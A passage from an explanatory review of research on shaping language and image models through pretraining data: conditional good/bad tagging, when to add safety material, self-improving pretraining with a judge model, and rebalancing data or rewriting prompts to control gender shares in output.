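The comparison also doesn't include a model that has never seen abuse. Mendu and colleagues classed as toxic 2.1% of the pages in C4, which Li and colleagues call clean. The best share of toxic text could be quite different for a larger model trained on a normal corpus, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) suggests that moderate filtering only slightly reduces a model's ability to recognise abuse. Removing the most toxic 9% of a widely used corpus lowered a combined score for toxic output by 18%, but lowered a score for identifying toxic text by only 1%.

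### Labelling and rewriting harmful text

Some methods keep harmful text in the corpus but change what the model learns from it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of each one. The model learned to predict the text and the tags in the usual way. To generate text, the software begins with the "good" tag.

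This fits the ordinary training objective, because a model that has learned a tagged corpus perfectly still matches it. The distribution of a piece of text x is a mixture of two parts:

p(x) = P(good) × p(x | good) + P(bad) × p(x | bad)

A model trained on text tagged as acceptable or harmful learns both kinds, and using the "acceptable" tag during generation restricts its output to the first. In models with 124 million parameters, tagging lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It balanced low toxicity and general ability better than filtering or three other methods. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on tagged text, even when the fine-tuning covered almost half of the training tokens.

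The classifier that tagged the sentences also scored the results, so the model may have improved partly by learning what that classifier scores well. Li and colleagues tested a similar method, which labelled each text in words as toxic or non-toxic. It cut toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. Tags can't do much about stereotypes. If 70% of the surgeons in the "good" sentences are men, a model given the "good" tag will still make 70% of its surgeons men.

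In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied when to add such material. They used harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, made-up conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and a tag that marks unsafe text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model received this material from the start, two others were trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, and a fourth was trained on only safe text throughout.

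With ordinary sampling, the base models that got the material after 20% or 60% of training were the least likely to continue a harmful request, and the model trained only on safe text was the most likely. This supports the idea that a model needs some exposure to harmful material. But the safe-only model was also trained without any of the refusals, so it may have lacked examples of how to respond rather than knowledge of what is harmful.

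The best timing changed when the software used the unsafe tag during generation, developing several continuations at once and dropping those that the model was likely to follow with the tag. The model that had seen the tag from the start was the safest with this method, probably because it had learned more reliably what the tag means. After fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, which can weaken safety training, starting at 20% worked best with ordinary sampling and starting at 0% worked best with the tag. Average scores on seven tests of general ability ranged from 35.6% to 37.2% across the four models, and the model that started at 0% scored highest. Models that started earlier also saw more of the safety material, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from amount. But more material didn't always make a model safer, so amount alone can't explain the results.

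Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, go further and replace part of next-token prediction. Their method, self-improving pretraining, uses an existing chat model to help train a new one. Each document is split into an opening and the next 128 tokens. The chat model rewrites those tokens if they are unsafe or of poor quality. It then judges the original, the rewrite and several attempts by the new model, and training makes the new model more likely to produce the best version. At first the new model's attempts are poor, so it learns mostly from the originals and rewrites.

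The method leaves the opening unchanged, even if it is abusive. Tan and colleagues argue that if developers deleted unsafe documents instead, the model would never practise moving from an unsafe opening to a safe continuation. They applied the method to a model with 1.4 billion parameters that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. Compared with further ordinary pretraining, it improved the safety score by 18.5% and the factuality score by 36.2% in relative terms. When they used the method to train the same model from scratch, safety improved by 14.4%.

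The method loses the protection that comes from matching the data, since a version the judge rates highly can become more common than it was in the corpus. Any preference the judge has, including one learned from its own pretraining data, can pass into the new model. For factuality, the judge is also instructed to treat the original human text as accurate, so a correct continuation of a page that repeats a popular falsehood could count as an error. The safety judge, which assesses one passage at a time, also misses stereotypes.

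### Choosing a group's share in the output

Developers can rebalance the data by changing how often each group appears in it, for example by adding pictures of female engineers. But Biderman and colleagues warn that this doesn't reliably produce the desired share in the output.

Training on equal numbers of men and women may not make a model draw them equally often, because captions can mention one gender more often than the other. The captions that Seshadri and colleagues studied state a mechanic's gender for 68% of women but only 30% of men. Suppose a developer selects 100 pictures of mechanics, half of them women, and these rates stay the same. Then 16 pictures of women and 35 of men would have captions without a gender word. The prompt "a mechanic" resembles those captions, so a model that matched the proportion of women in those pictures would draw women 31% of the time. To get 50%,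 the developer would have to raise the share of women in the training pictures to 69%.

That correction would work for only one kind of prompt. The share of women among the attorneys Stable Diffusion generated varied widely with the prompt's wording, so no single share in the data would suit every prompt. Guidance and the number of sampling steps can also change the result after training. In language models, post-training can shift the output further in ways the balance of the data doesn't predict, as it did in Olmo 3's stories about workers.

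A developer could train a model, measure its output, adjust the data and train again, but each attempt would be expensive and the next model might respond differently. Biderman and colleagues want a theory that predicts the resulting bias, just as developers can already forecast a large model's loss from smaller training runs. They say that each stage of training could strengthen, preserve or weaken a bias, and that researchers have rarely tracked one through the whole process.

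The paper also describes the opposing view, that developers don't need such a theory as long as testing and later corrections keep improving their systems. Some safety researchers add that people already use these models, so preventing harm can't wait until someone understands training better. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick corrections are often necessary, but object that they often fail in new situations and don't help anyone anticipate the next problem. They give the example of Google Photos, which labelled Black people as apes. After years of unsuccessful repairs, Google turned off primate recognition.

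However, a correction after training can fix a single, clearly defined share, such as the share of women in images of engineers, even where rebalancing the data can't. Biderman and colleagues criticise OpenAI for secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts for its image generator DALL-E 2, because this left the model's associations unchanged. But Stable Diffusion's images almost always match the gender stated in the prompt. If they show women for 10% of prompts for an engineer, adding "female" to 45% of those prompts would raise the share to about 50% without retraining.

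The developer would need such a rule for every trait and every type of prompt, and would have to avoid applying the rules where they make no sense, such as in a picture of a historical event. The rules also work only while the developer controls the software around the model. Someone who downloads an open model can leave out the added words and get the original proportions back.
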